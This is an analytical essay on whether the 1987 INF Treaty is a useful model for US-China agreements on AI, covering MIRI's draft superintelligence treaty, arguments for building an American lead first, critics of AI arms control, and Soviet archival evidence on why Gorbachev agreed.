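Kissinger and Allison, however, did not want a pause. They considered three proposals: abolishing AI, putting it under the control of a global body, and the six-month halt to development that Elon Musk had demanded. They thought all three repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear era, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed handing its atomic bombs to a United Nations authority that would be the only holder of such weapons, but the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival, so by their account the treaty Sanders wants would have no precedent.

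They also did not think nuclear arms control could simply be copied. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI and competing fiercely with each other. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that an adversary can count, while the important advances in AI take place in laboratories and in people's heads. Arms control also took decades to develop, and they thought AI would allow less time. They saw a reason to start talking early because they expected that restraints would have to come before governments built AI into their security systems.

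They asked for modest first steps. Presidents Biden and Xi should meet privately, perhaps around a summit in San Francisco that November, and each should explain how he saw the risks and what his government was doing about them. A joint group of scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would come later and might lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

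### A draft agreement

MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers think developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the fullest draft so far of an agreement the two governments might sign. The team presents it as an example that real negotiators would rewrite.

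The draft is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which may take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build such a system, so the parties would also promise not to permit work that materially advances towards one.

Any state could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. They could later admit other powerful states to the council.

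The central prohibition is a set of compute thresholds.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
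| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Ban |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, so the agreement would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already reached. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do. They limit computation instead because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they set the limit low because no one knows what scale is dangerous.

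A second group of rules covers the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so somebody with a few undeclared chips could not do much. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

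The draft also restricts research, which its authors call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better algorithms would gradually make the compute thresholds useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 1/200 as many in five years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The parties would therefore ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Developers of medium-sized models could use only techniques on an approved list.

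The rules would also have to cover countries that do not sign, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The members would deny these countries AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would use diplomacy and sanctions against any state that still tried to build one. If those failed, the members could take other measures to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

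The draft relies on verification instead of trust. It is written on the expectation that China will assume the United States is hiding chips, and that the United States will assume the same of China. It therefore leaves each country free to check on the other with its own intelligence services, rather than relying on the technical body alone.

Each article comes with notes on its precedents. The main ones for the opening articles are as follows.

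| Part of the draft | Precedents it names |
|---|---|
| Preamble and basic commitment | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons; the ban on blinding laser weapons |
| Governing bodies | The INF and START treaties, for leaving verification to each party; the NPT's inspection system, for the Executive Council; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for inspections at short notice |
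| Limits on training | The 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests; the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty; START I |
| Declaring and gathering chips | The Washington Naval Treaty, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT; also SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty, for not interfering with the other side's national technical means |

The draft therefore cites the INF Treaty in two places, both times alongside other agreements and because of how the parties checked compliance. It does not argue that Washington and Beijing can agree because Reagan and Gorbachev did. Its preamble follows the NPT, which is closer to what the draft proposes because it was also meant to stop a technology from spreading across the world. The draft uses all these precedents only to show that such measures are politically and practically feasible, and treats whether they would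 work for AI as a separate question.

### Build a lead first

The opposing argument, based on the same history, is for delay. Its premises are that Moscow gave way because it was losing, that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can win, and that the United States can change China's mind by slowing its access to chips.

The simplest argument would be that NATO's missiles, deployed from November 1983, led to the treaty, since Moscow agreed to remove its own only after they had arrived. Roger Zakheim, director of the Reagan Institute, makes a broader claim about the decade in *Winning The Long Game*, a Hoover Institution interview about his book on Reagan's military build-up. He says the build-up hastened the end of a Soviet Union already struggling with a weak economy and ageing leaders. But he is explaining how the Cold War ended, and does not offer the treaty as a model for AI.

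Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, connects the INF Treaty with AI in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Without relying on the deployments, he argues that the Soviet Union accepted the treaty because of the cost of the arms race and because American advances in missile defence and precision strike were weakening its position. To show how unequal the bargain was, he points out that the Soviet Union destroyed 825 launchers and the United States 283.

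McGuire concludes from this and earlier treaties that states agree to limit strategic weapons only when they already have rough parity, or when one of them has decided that it cannot win and would do better to settle for second place. He finds no case in which a country that was behind but still hoped to catch up accepted limits on a technology this important.

He thinks this is China's position in AI. In September he estimated the American lead at six months to a year and wrote that China still believed it could overtake the United States. Both governments want to reduce the risks, but they want the lead more because they regard it as vital to their survival as powers.

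McGuire had made the policy case before the May summit, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. As evidence of Beijing's motives, he cites the only official dialogue on AI safety between the two governments, held in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, who described the risks they thought most widely shared. China sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on chip exports. McGuire concludes that Beijing wants such talks mainly to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

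He adds two reasons from Chinese history and military thought. Leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing before that crisis, but within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. He regards the 2024 accord on human control of nuclear weapons as sensible but unlikely to lead to much, because he can think of no other military use of AI that the United States and China would both willingly give up.

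McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. The United States could relax its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then kept its promises. It could keep its current policy and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to have the same effect as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by tightening the controls until China could no longer catch up. He rejects the first two because American security would depend on Chinese goodwill in one case and on a disaster in the other.

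McGuire argues that maximum pressure could work because Chinese developers depend heavily on American computing power. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by buying American chips that export rules still allow, renting others through cloud services, smuggling them through other countries, or making their own with American equipment. McGuire thinks closing these routes could extend the American lead, which he estimated that spring at eight months, to 18 or 24 months.

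He expects a lead of that size to reverse Beijing's calculation. If China saw the gap widening and regarded American AI as a serious threat to its security, it would want a treaty that placed even modest limits on the United States. China would have little bargaining power, but it would be more likely to comply for fear that Washington's better models could detect a violation and help punish it. Until then, McGuire would allow talks on safety but keep export controls off the agenda. He points out that the superpowers never helped each other build nuclear weapons, and he sees no reason for the United States to help China build advanced AI.

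By November, McGuire's argument was appearing without his name. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, an article in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) reports that "US policy hawks" want an AI agreement with China and that American policymakers think the US lead should first grow to as much as two years. Mahmood does not identify these people, but his sentence on when past treaties succeeded matches one in McGuire's September article almost word for word, and the two-year target is the top of McGuire's range. The article is therefore weak evidence of how many people in Washington hold this view.

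Goldstein and Salib also want to use pressure, but they argue that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. McGuire wants China to reach the point of accepting an unequal bargain, as he believes Gorbachev did. Goldstein and Salib instead think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI and use the threat to encourage a mutual deal.

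### Where the arguments meet and divide

The two camps give different advice but agree on several points. McGuire believes the United States and China will eventually have to negotiate an agreement that keeps both from deploying dangerous models. He and MIRI's researchers assume that neither government will trust the other, and they regard control over the supply of AI chips as the main practical tool. When they wrote, they also agreed that the two governments were not ready to sign.

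They also share the assumption that the goal should be a binding limit on AI itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating a dialogue on risk as if it were an arms control negotiation over developing and deploying models. The criticism applies at least as well to Sanders and MIRI, who want much tighter limits than McGuire does.

Their plans for the meantime are incompatible. American companies would have to keep training more powerful models to build a lead of 18 to 24 months, but Sanders would pause that training and MIRI would prohibit it. MIRI's researchers also think delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may start building secret facilities. McGuire thinks talks held too early would fail or produce promises that China would not keep.

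They disagree about whether China would accept limits on AI while it still believes it can catch up. McGuire says it would not, and that only a wider American lead can change this. Scher and colleagues think leaders in both countries would find the political will, whichever country was ahead, if they understood how likely extinction was.

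## The argument that the treaty is a poor guide to AI

Critics of the comparison think AI differs too much from missiles for the INF Treaty to be a useful model. Some reject any AI treaty with China. Others would welcome agreements but think it is a mistake to try to eliminate a class of systems. A few would borrow arms control methods but deny that the rivalry with China is like the one with the Soviet Union. Most of these critics write about arms control in general, but their objections apply to the INF Treaty because it covered weapons with the features they say AI lacks.

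### Four differences between missiles and AI

Each side had a definite number of missiles, and the other side could check that number against what it saw. Trained models are harder to count because they are files that their owners can copy.

The missiles also belonged to governments. American companies built the Pershing II, but only for the US government, which could end production by signing the treaty. Private companies own most frontier models and sell them to the public. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

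The Pershing II missile had only one purpose, so scrapping it did not harm the civilian economy, and an inspector at a missile base learned little about the rest of the country. A single AI model can write software, help design a drug and plan a cyberattack, so restricting it could also limit civilian work, and inspecting it could reveal more than its military uses.

Finally, both governments could do without the missiles, since each kept long-range forces that could still have destroyed the other if it cheated. Many critics expect AI to become a main source of economic and military strength, which neither country would willingly give up.

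AI would be both more valuable than the missiles and harder to see. These differences make each other worse, because the more valuable a technology is, the less cheating a government can tolerate.

### Against any AI treaty with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an AI treaty because it intends to break it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank where Michaela Dodge works, published an earlier version in July. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

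Critics argue that China would have two motives to cheat on an AI treaty. American companies would mostly obey it because the law would require them to, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any rule that slowed other countries while it secretly sped up.

McGuire expects China to refuse serious limits for as long as it hopes to catch up, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect China to welcome them. The disagreement is about whether violations would be detected. A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits it must keep, but good reason to accept limits it could secretly break while its rival complied.

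Their evidence of Chinese intentions is indirect. They cite China's record of avoiding its obligations under trade agreements and an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about thirty targets. China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation only a few months earlier. Their examples of broken arms treaties, however, come from Germany between the world wars and from the Soviet Union and Russia. They add that a country that obeys a treaty stops learning about the restricted weapons, while a country that cheats keeps learning.

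Dodge and Hochberg also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's intentions. They say it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap. Countries compete in AI through chips, factories, engineers and electricity, and one model can do legal work in the morning and write fraudulent emails at noon without any change that an inspector could find. (A footnote discloses that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the two authors, and that they edited it.)

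Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to act without China's consent. It would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people while developing its own AI as fast as possible. They think strict enforcement could preserve Western control of these inputs for up to ten years. McGuire also wants tighter controls, but as a way to bring China to an agreement later. Dodge and Hochberg do not expect any treaty to restrain authoritarian governments.

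Their support for export controls fits awkwardly with their objection to treaties. They say that inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing power, but the United States could not deny China chips without knowing where the chips go. They acknowledge that some chips evade the current controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. They take such evasion as a sign that nobody could enforce a treaty, but it also counts against export controls. Their best answer would be that export controls can succeed by just slowing China down, whereas a ban on dangerous models might fail if even one project evaded it.

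R Street, a free-market American think tank, published a milder argument shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026. It recommends talking to China about AI but signing nothing, and cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The other signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had spent years planning their fleets around its limits when Japan abandoned them in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

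R Street's article argues that an AI treaty could fail in either way, because AI has no unit comparable to naval tonnage and a research programme that followed the rules would look the same as one that broke them. The Soviet case is weaker evidence against a treaty with inspections, though, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system for verifying compliance, as Daley points out. To apply its warning to a treaty like the INF Treaty, R Street would have to show that even inspectors with access to the laboratories could not tell permitted AI research from forbidden research.

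R Street instead recommends the model of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped the two governments communicate in a crisis and did not limit anyone's weapons. Trump and Xi could set up crisis channels and discuss shared concerns, and voluntary norms might follow. R Street objects to the US Treasury leading the talks, because finance officials may be tempted to produce binding commitments that look good at a summit.

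The two governments have since done something close to this. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. The White House said afterwards that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American summary of the summit also mentioned a channel for communicating about incidents.

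Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these steps confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, since they leave both countries free to develop AI as they like and include no verification. R Street would count that freedom as an advantage, while Sanders and MIRI's researchers see it as leaving the main danger unaddressed.

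### Agreements that stop short of elimination

A government can favour arms control and still doubt that the INF Treaty is the right kind of agreement for AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also list treaties that stop a technology from spreading, limits on numbers and rules on use. Few agreements of any kind had inspections like the INF Treaty's. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. They place the INF Treaty in a period of independent inspection from the 1970s to the 1990s, and say such inspection has since decayed.

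Rules on use are the most familiar alternative to a complete ban. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) argued that a complete ban on military AI is probably not feasible because the technology is so widely available, but that governments might prohibit particular uses. Such rules have a mixed record. The ban on lasers designed to blind people has worked well so far, while earlier attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed in wartime.

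*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers a wider range of options in five essays on how a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might affect relations between states. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays. The editors write that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, but the essays differ a good deal on what should replace it.

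Sarah Kreps relies most directly on the point about counting. She writes that nuclear weapons were ideal for treaties because they were visible and countable, whereas code can be copied, hidden or shown selectively. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may badly misjudge each other's progress, so she would shorten it. Under her proposal, companies and governments would develop AGI quickly while publishing test results and information about the computing power they use. They might also agree on common methods for simulating crises. Kreps accepts that a country could lose by being open while its rival stays secretive, so she expects transparency to come in small steps that the other side can check.

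Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger, because companies and countries in a race will neglect safety. He proposes minimum standards for keeping AI systems under human control, protecting the most capable models from theft, and preventing models from helping anyone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Inspectors would track advanced chips and account for how their owners used them, leaving as little unexplained computing power as possible. A violator could lose access to new chips or face sanctions, and in extreme cases a coalition might threaten force.

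The editors' summary does not describe Brundage's position well. He models verification partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency and on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. He differs from supporters of a superintelligence ban mainly in what he would restrict. He would let the two countries keep competing to build better models as long as both observed the minimum standards.

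James Fearon questions whether AGI would be as decisive as people fear. A country with nuclear weapons can deter invasion even when its rival is far richer and better armed. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AGI could find and destroy every hidden missile and submarine in a first strike, since thousands of steps would have to work together and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. He thinks AGI is just as unlikely to provide a perfect defence, because an enemy could smuggle a bomb into the country instead of firing a missile.

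If Fearon is right, coming second would not leave China or the United States helpless, and neither would need to take desperate measures to win. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. Washington and Beijing might cooperate to prevent this, as Washington and Moscow did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he expects it to be much harder because the same biological knowledge has large medical benefits.

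Karl Mueller asks how to stop a country that is losing the race to AGI from attacking its rival's data centres or researchers. A government can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the other side through transparency and shared technology. Some of these measures conflict, because a country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. The threat of retaliation deters less when the attacker thinks it can stay anonymous. Mueller recommends resilient infrastructure, US-Chinese dialogue and, for the country in the lead, less boasting about what AGI will do. His approach would make the race less likely to cause a war but would not slow it.

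Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the strongest case that the usual methods cannot work. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is used so widely across the economy that effective inspection would expose too many secrets. They propose making AI weapons easier to tell apart from civilian systems, rather than limiting AI itself.

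Vaynman and Volpe use rockets as their precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos but kept the civilian launchers above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware and networks or to carry a technical marker. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" to enforce these standards. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

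The cartel might make later limits on AI weapons possible. It would do little about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control, which is a large part of what Sanders and MIRI want to prevent.

Perry World House has since narrowed its aim. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says a return to the superpower era's treaties is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers". Perry World House sees more promise in agreements on AI's role in nuclear forces, and in November it launched a project to identify some that Beijing and different American leaders might accept.

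### Borrowing the methods but not the bargain

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI as "methodological, not strategic". Daley thinks the experience of nuclear negotiators can help the designers of an AI agreement decide what monitors should look for, what else they would learn by looking, and how much doubt each government can accept. In early 1963, for instance, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political choices rather than the results of a technical calculation, and the negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same kind of choice.

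In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) similarly recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and avoiding plans built around the worst case. He also proposes an exchange between verification experts.

But Daley does not think the same strategic bargain would work for AI. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both rivals accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. The INF Treaty is a good example because it left both sides' long-range forces in place. If winning the AI race could bring a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have no similar reason to hold back. Better inspection would not help, Daley argues, because "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

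Daley therefore examines only the smaller bargain, in which both sides declare their training runs and allow monitoring but accept no ceiling. This could suit two rivals who expect to keep competing and doubt that a short lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse even this, since a warning would give the other side time to respond. Daley assumes that a common interest exists and does not try to prove it.

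### How much each difference matters

The critics do not rely equally on all four differences, and some of them reject one or more.

| Author | Hard to count | Privately owned | Many purposes | Too valuable to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | Central | Only American companies would obey | Central | Central |
| R Street | Central | Not used | Not used | Limits would let rivals catch up |
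| Kreps | Central | Companies' plans may diverge from governments' | Not used | Not used |
| Brundage | Disputed: inspectors can track chips | Companies neglect safety under competition | Makes checking use harder | Not used |
| Fearon | Not used | Not used | Central for biology | Doubted for military power |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Inspectors cannot tell uses apart | Companies could help enforce standards | Central | Not used |
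| Daley | Data centres are visible, abilities are not | Companies would carry out much of the agreement | Monitoring may expose permitted work | Central, if a lead could last |

Of the differences between missiles and AI, the difficulty of counting is the easiest to dispute. Models are hard to count, but the chips that train them are physical objects, and even Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on tracking them. Their stronger objection is that counting chips would not reveal what a country was using them for.

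Private ownership is an obstacle but probably not a decisive one, since governments already impose treaty obligations on private industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dodge and Hochberg's version of the objection is more serious because it concerns whether both governments would enforce the rules equally.

The value of AI is the hardest difference to overcome, since it would remain even if inspectors could see everything. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect the country that comes second in AI, then AI is less decisive than Daley fears it could be, and a government could risk an agreement that its rival might break. But Fearon's argument concerns conquest and coercion. It gives a government no reason to forgo the economic benefits of better models, and it makes a treaty seem less urgent.

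### The supporters' reply

Supporters of a treaty answer that no precedent matches exactly or needs to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement acknowledges that the technology is unprecedented but says that countries know how to solve this kind of problem. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI describes US-Soviet arms agreements, including those that eliminated certain kinds of missile, as useful analogies.

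MIRI's draft does not depend on any single precedent fitting as a whole, which is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the INF Treaty merely because AI is not a missile. That answer is weaker where AI differs from all the precedents in the same way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for the draft's preamble, let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while MIRI's agreement would stop the two leading AI powers from building the systems they most want.

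## What brought the Soviet Union to agree

The two camps in the AI debate rely on different explanations of why the Soviet Union agreed. If Gorbachev signed because NATO's missiles and American technology had left him no better choice, the United States should build up its strength before it bargains with China. If he signed because he had come to see the arms race as dangerous and ruinous, American pressure may have mattered little or even made it harder for him to agree. Historians also point to Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and to protests and party politics in Western Europe.

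The evidence is better for the Soviet political leadership than for the military. Notes survive from several 1987 meetings of the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, along with papers that Gorbachev's advisers wrote for him. But Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, point out that the archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed. Historians have to reconstruct what the military thought from memoirs, interviews and the files of Moscow's former allies.

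### 1983 and 1987 compared

The two governments negotiated over much the same missiles twice, failing the first time and succeeding the second.

| Period | New US missiles in Europe | Soviet leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | Planned | Brezhnev, then Andropov | No agreement |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | Arriving | Andropov, then Chernenko | Soviet walkout, then a decision to resume talks |
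| March 1985 to February 1987 | In place and increasing | Gorbachev | Soviet concessions, but no treaty because of the dispute over SDI |
| February to December 1987 | In place | Gorbachev | Treaty |

Deploying missiles was not enough to bring the Soviet Union to agree. The threat of deployment produced no treaty, and when the first missiles arrived, Soviet leaders left the talks. The Soviet Union agreed only four years later, under a new leader.

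NATO's deployment could still have been necessary. No one can show that it was not, because the Pershing IIs were already in Europe when Gorbachev took power and stayed until the treaty removed them. Had protesters stopped the deployment in 1983, he might have scrapped the SS-20s anyway. In 1988 he announced large cuts in conventional forces at the United Nations without waiting for a treaty. But he might also have kept the SS-20s, since NATO would have had little to offer in return.

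It is also hard to show that everything depended on Gorbachev. His arrival was not sufficient either, since he was in power for almost two years before he separated the missiles from SDI. Andropov and Chernenko together faced the deployed missiles for less than a year and a half, too short a time to tell whether leaders like them would have given way. Bohlen and colleagues think the story might have been entirely different if either man had lived longer. But they also report that by the end of 1984, with Chernenko still in office, Moscow was quietly signalling that it wanted to resume negotiations.

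Bohlen and colleagues, writing as former negotiators, attribute the eventual success to political change (chiefly Gorbachev), NATO's unity, terms that met both sides' security needs, the insurance that long-range weapons provided, new ideas about verification, and diplomacy at many levels. Some of these conditions also existed in 1983. For instance, both sides had ample long-range weapons throughout, so the insurance these provided may have been necessary for a treaty but cannot explain why the second attempt succeeded.

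### Deployment and military pressure

Soviet behavior was largely what we would expect if pressure explains the treaty. Soviet leaders began to yield after the American missiles arrived in Europe, and they most wanted to remove the missile they feared most. Bohlen and colleagues find that Moscow never accepted the missiles, above all the Pershing II. Its aim hardly changed between 1981 and 1987, but it was willing to concede much more once the missiles were in place.

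In October 1986, at a meeting to prepare for Reykjavik, Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple", so the fear he described in his memoirs was not a later addition. Soviet officials thought the missile could kill their leadership before anyone had time to react. The American diplomat Jack Matlock and the CIA analyst Douglas MacEachin thought it lacked the range and accuracy for that, but according to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviets never believed them.

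Pavel Palazhchenko, Gorbachev's interpreter, supports this explanation. In The World's *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask 'What next?'*, he recalls that Soviet hardliners saw little point in negotiating until the American deployment changed their minds. His testimony carries some weight because he had no reason to flatter NATO, though he gave it more than thirty years later. On the American side, Sherrett (1992) likewise argues in *The Dual Track Decision and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Force Treaty* that deployment let the United States negotiate from "a position of strength". Sherrett, a US Army major, wrote this staff-college thesis before most of the Soviet records were available.

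Pressure also worked on a smaller scale in April 1987, when Shultz told Gorbachev that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if the treaty left out the SS-23. When Gorbachev complained that the Americans were not treating his country as a great power, Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you," and Gorbachev gave up the missile.

The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that American technology forced Moscow to agree. McGuire includes missile defence among the advances that weakened the Soviet position. But Beth Fischer, in a chapter of *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), describes how Soviet scientists, who had considered a similar system in the late 1970s, concluded that SDI was unlikely to work any time soon. They advised against matching it because cheap countermeasures could overwhelm it if the Americans ever built it. Gorbachev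 told the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI", but he took almost a year to act on that view.

The timing is the reverse of what McGuire's account would predict. Gorbachev let SDI block an agreement at Reykjavik while he still feared it, and he signed the treaty after his fear had faded. He was still warning Reagan about offensive weapons in space in September 1987, but by then he no longer let the issue hold up the treaty. Fischer adds that Reagan's build-up and SDI gave Soviet conservatives an argument against disarmament. This does not necessarily contradict Palazhchenko, because the Pershing II gave those conservatives something to bargain for even though SDI gave them a reason not to bargain.

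### Gorbachev's new priorities

If Gorbachev's own priorities were decisive, he should have made concessions that nobody had forced on him, in other areas as well as missiles, and over objections at home. There is plenty of evidence for this too. His government offered to cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. At the Washington summit Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, suggested that inspectors count the bombs on each side's aircraft, and it was Paul Nitze who answered, "We cannot agree to that." (Bohlen and colleagues remember the bargaining over the INF Treaty differently, with the Americans making nearly all the demands for inspection and the Soviets often resisting.)

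Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race no matter what. He could take the risk because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally", and the country needed relief from an exhausting burden. This is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's comparison, nine months later, to a gun at the temple. Perhaps he thought an American attack very unlikely but still disliked having only a few minutes to respond to a false alarm.

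Gorbachev also overrode his own generals. Officers objected strongly to losing the SS-23, which they had tested only to 400 kilometres. On 14 April 1987, Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of the room until they had finished discussing the shorter-range missiles with Shultz. The next day's newspapers made it look as if Akhromeyev had been there throughout. Two days after the meeting, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and he did not formally announce the decision to its members until July, according to the National Security Archive.

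The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May, a West German named Mathias Rust flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more loyal minister. Officers who kept complaining faced threats of party discipline. The Americans were right to insist on including the missile. An internal Soviet paper of October 1987 put the range of a modified version at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans.

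Another Soviet leader might well have refused to sign the same treaty, but Gorbachev did not invent the policy behind it alone. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that the army's war plans would fail on a nuclear battlefield. The plans required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies concluded that they could not manage even 50 and that most would die of radiation. Soviet planners therefore had a military reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe, where the Soviet Union had the larger conventional army.

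Akhromeyev's staff began drafting a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in the spring of 1985, and Gorbachev announced it in January 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton think the staff wanted to keep the Soviet advantage in conventional forces and get rid of the Pershing II. The staff put the chance of American acceptance close to zero, much as Weinberger had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and one of his spokesmen later said that he trapped the generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting it.

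Economic trouble is a weaker explanation than McGuire suggests. Gorbachev believed that the arms race was devastating the Soviet economy, but the economy was already weak under his predecessors, and they kept deploying SS-20s. Economic weakness therefore cannot explain the change without a leader who drew a different conclusion from it.

The best-documented decision, to separate the missiles from SDI, depended instead on American politics. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow and told Akhromeyev that the Soviet package would fail. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the visit. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was in trouble over the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money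 to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He added that the Republican right was strong and an election was coming. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, Yakovlev wrote, he had to start with a separate deal on the missiles.

The Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev also argued that a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo approved the change the next day, with every member present, including Sokolov, speaking in favour.

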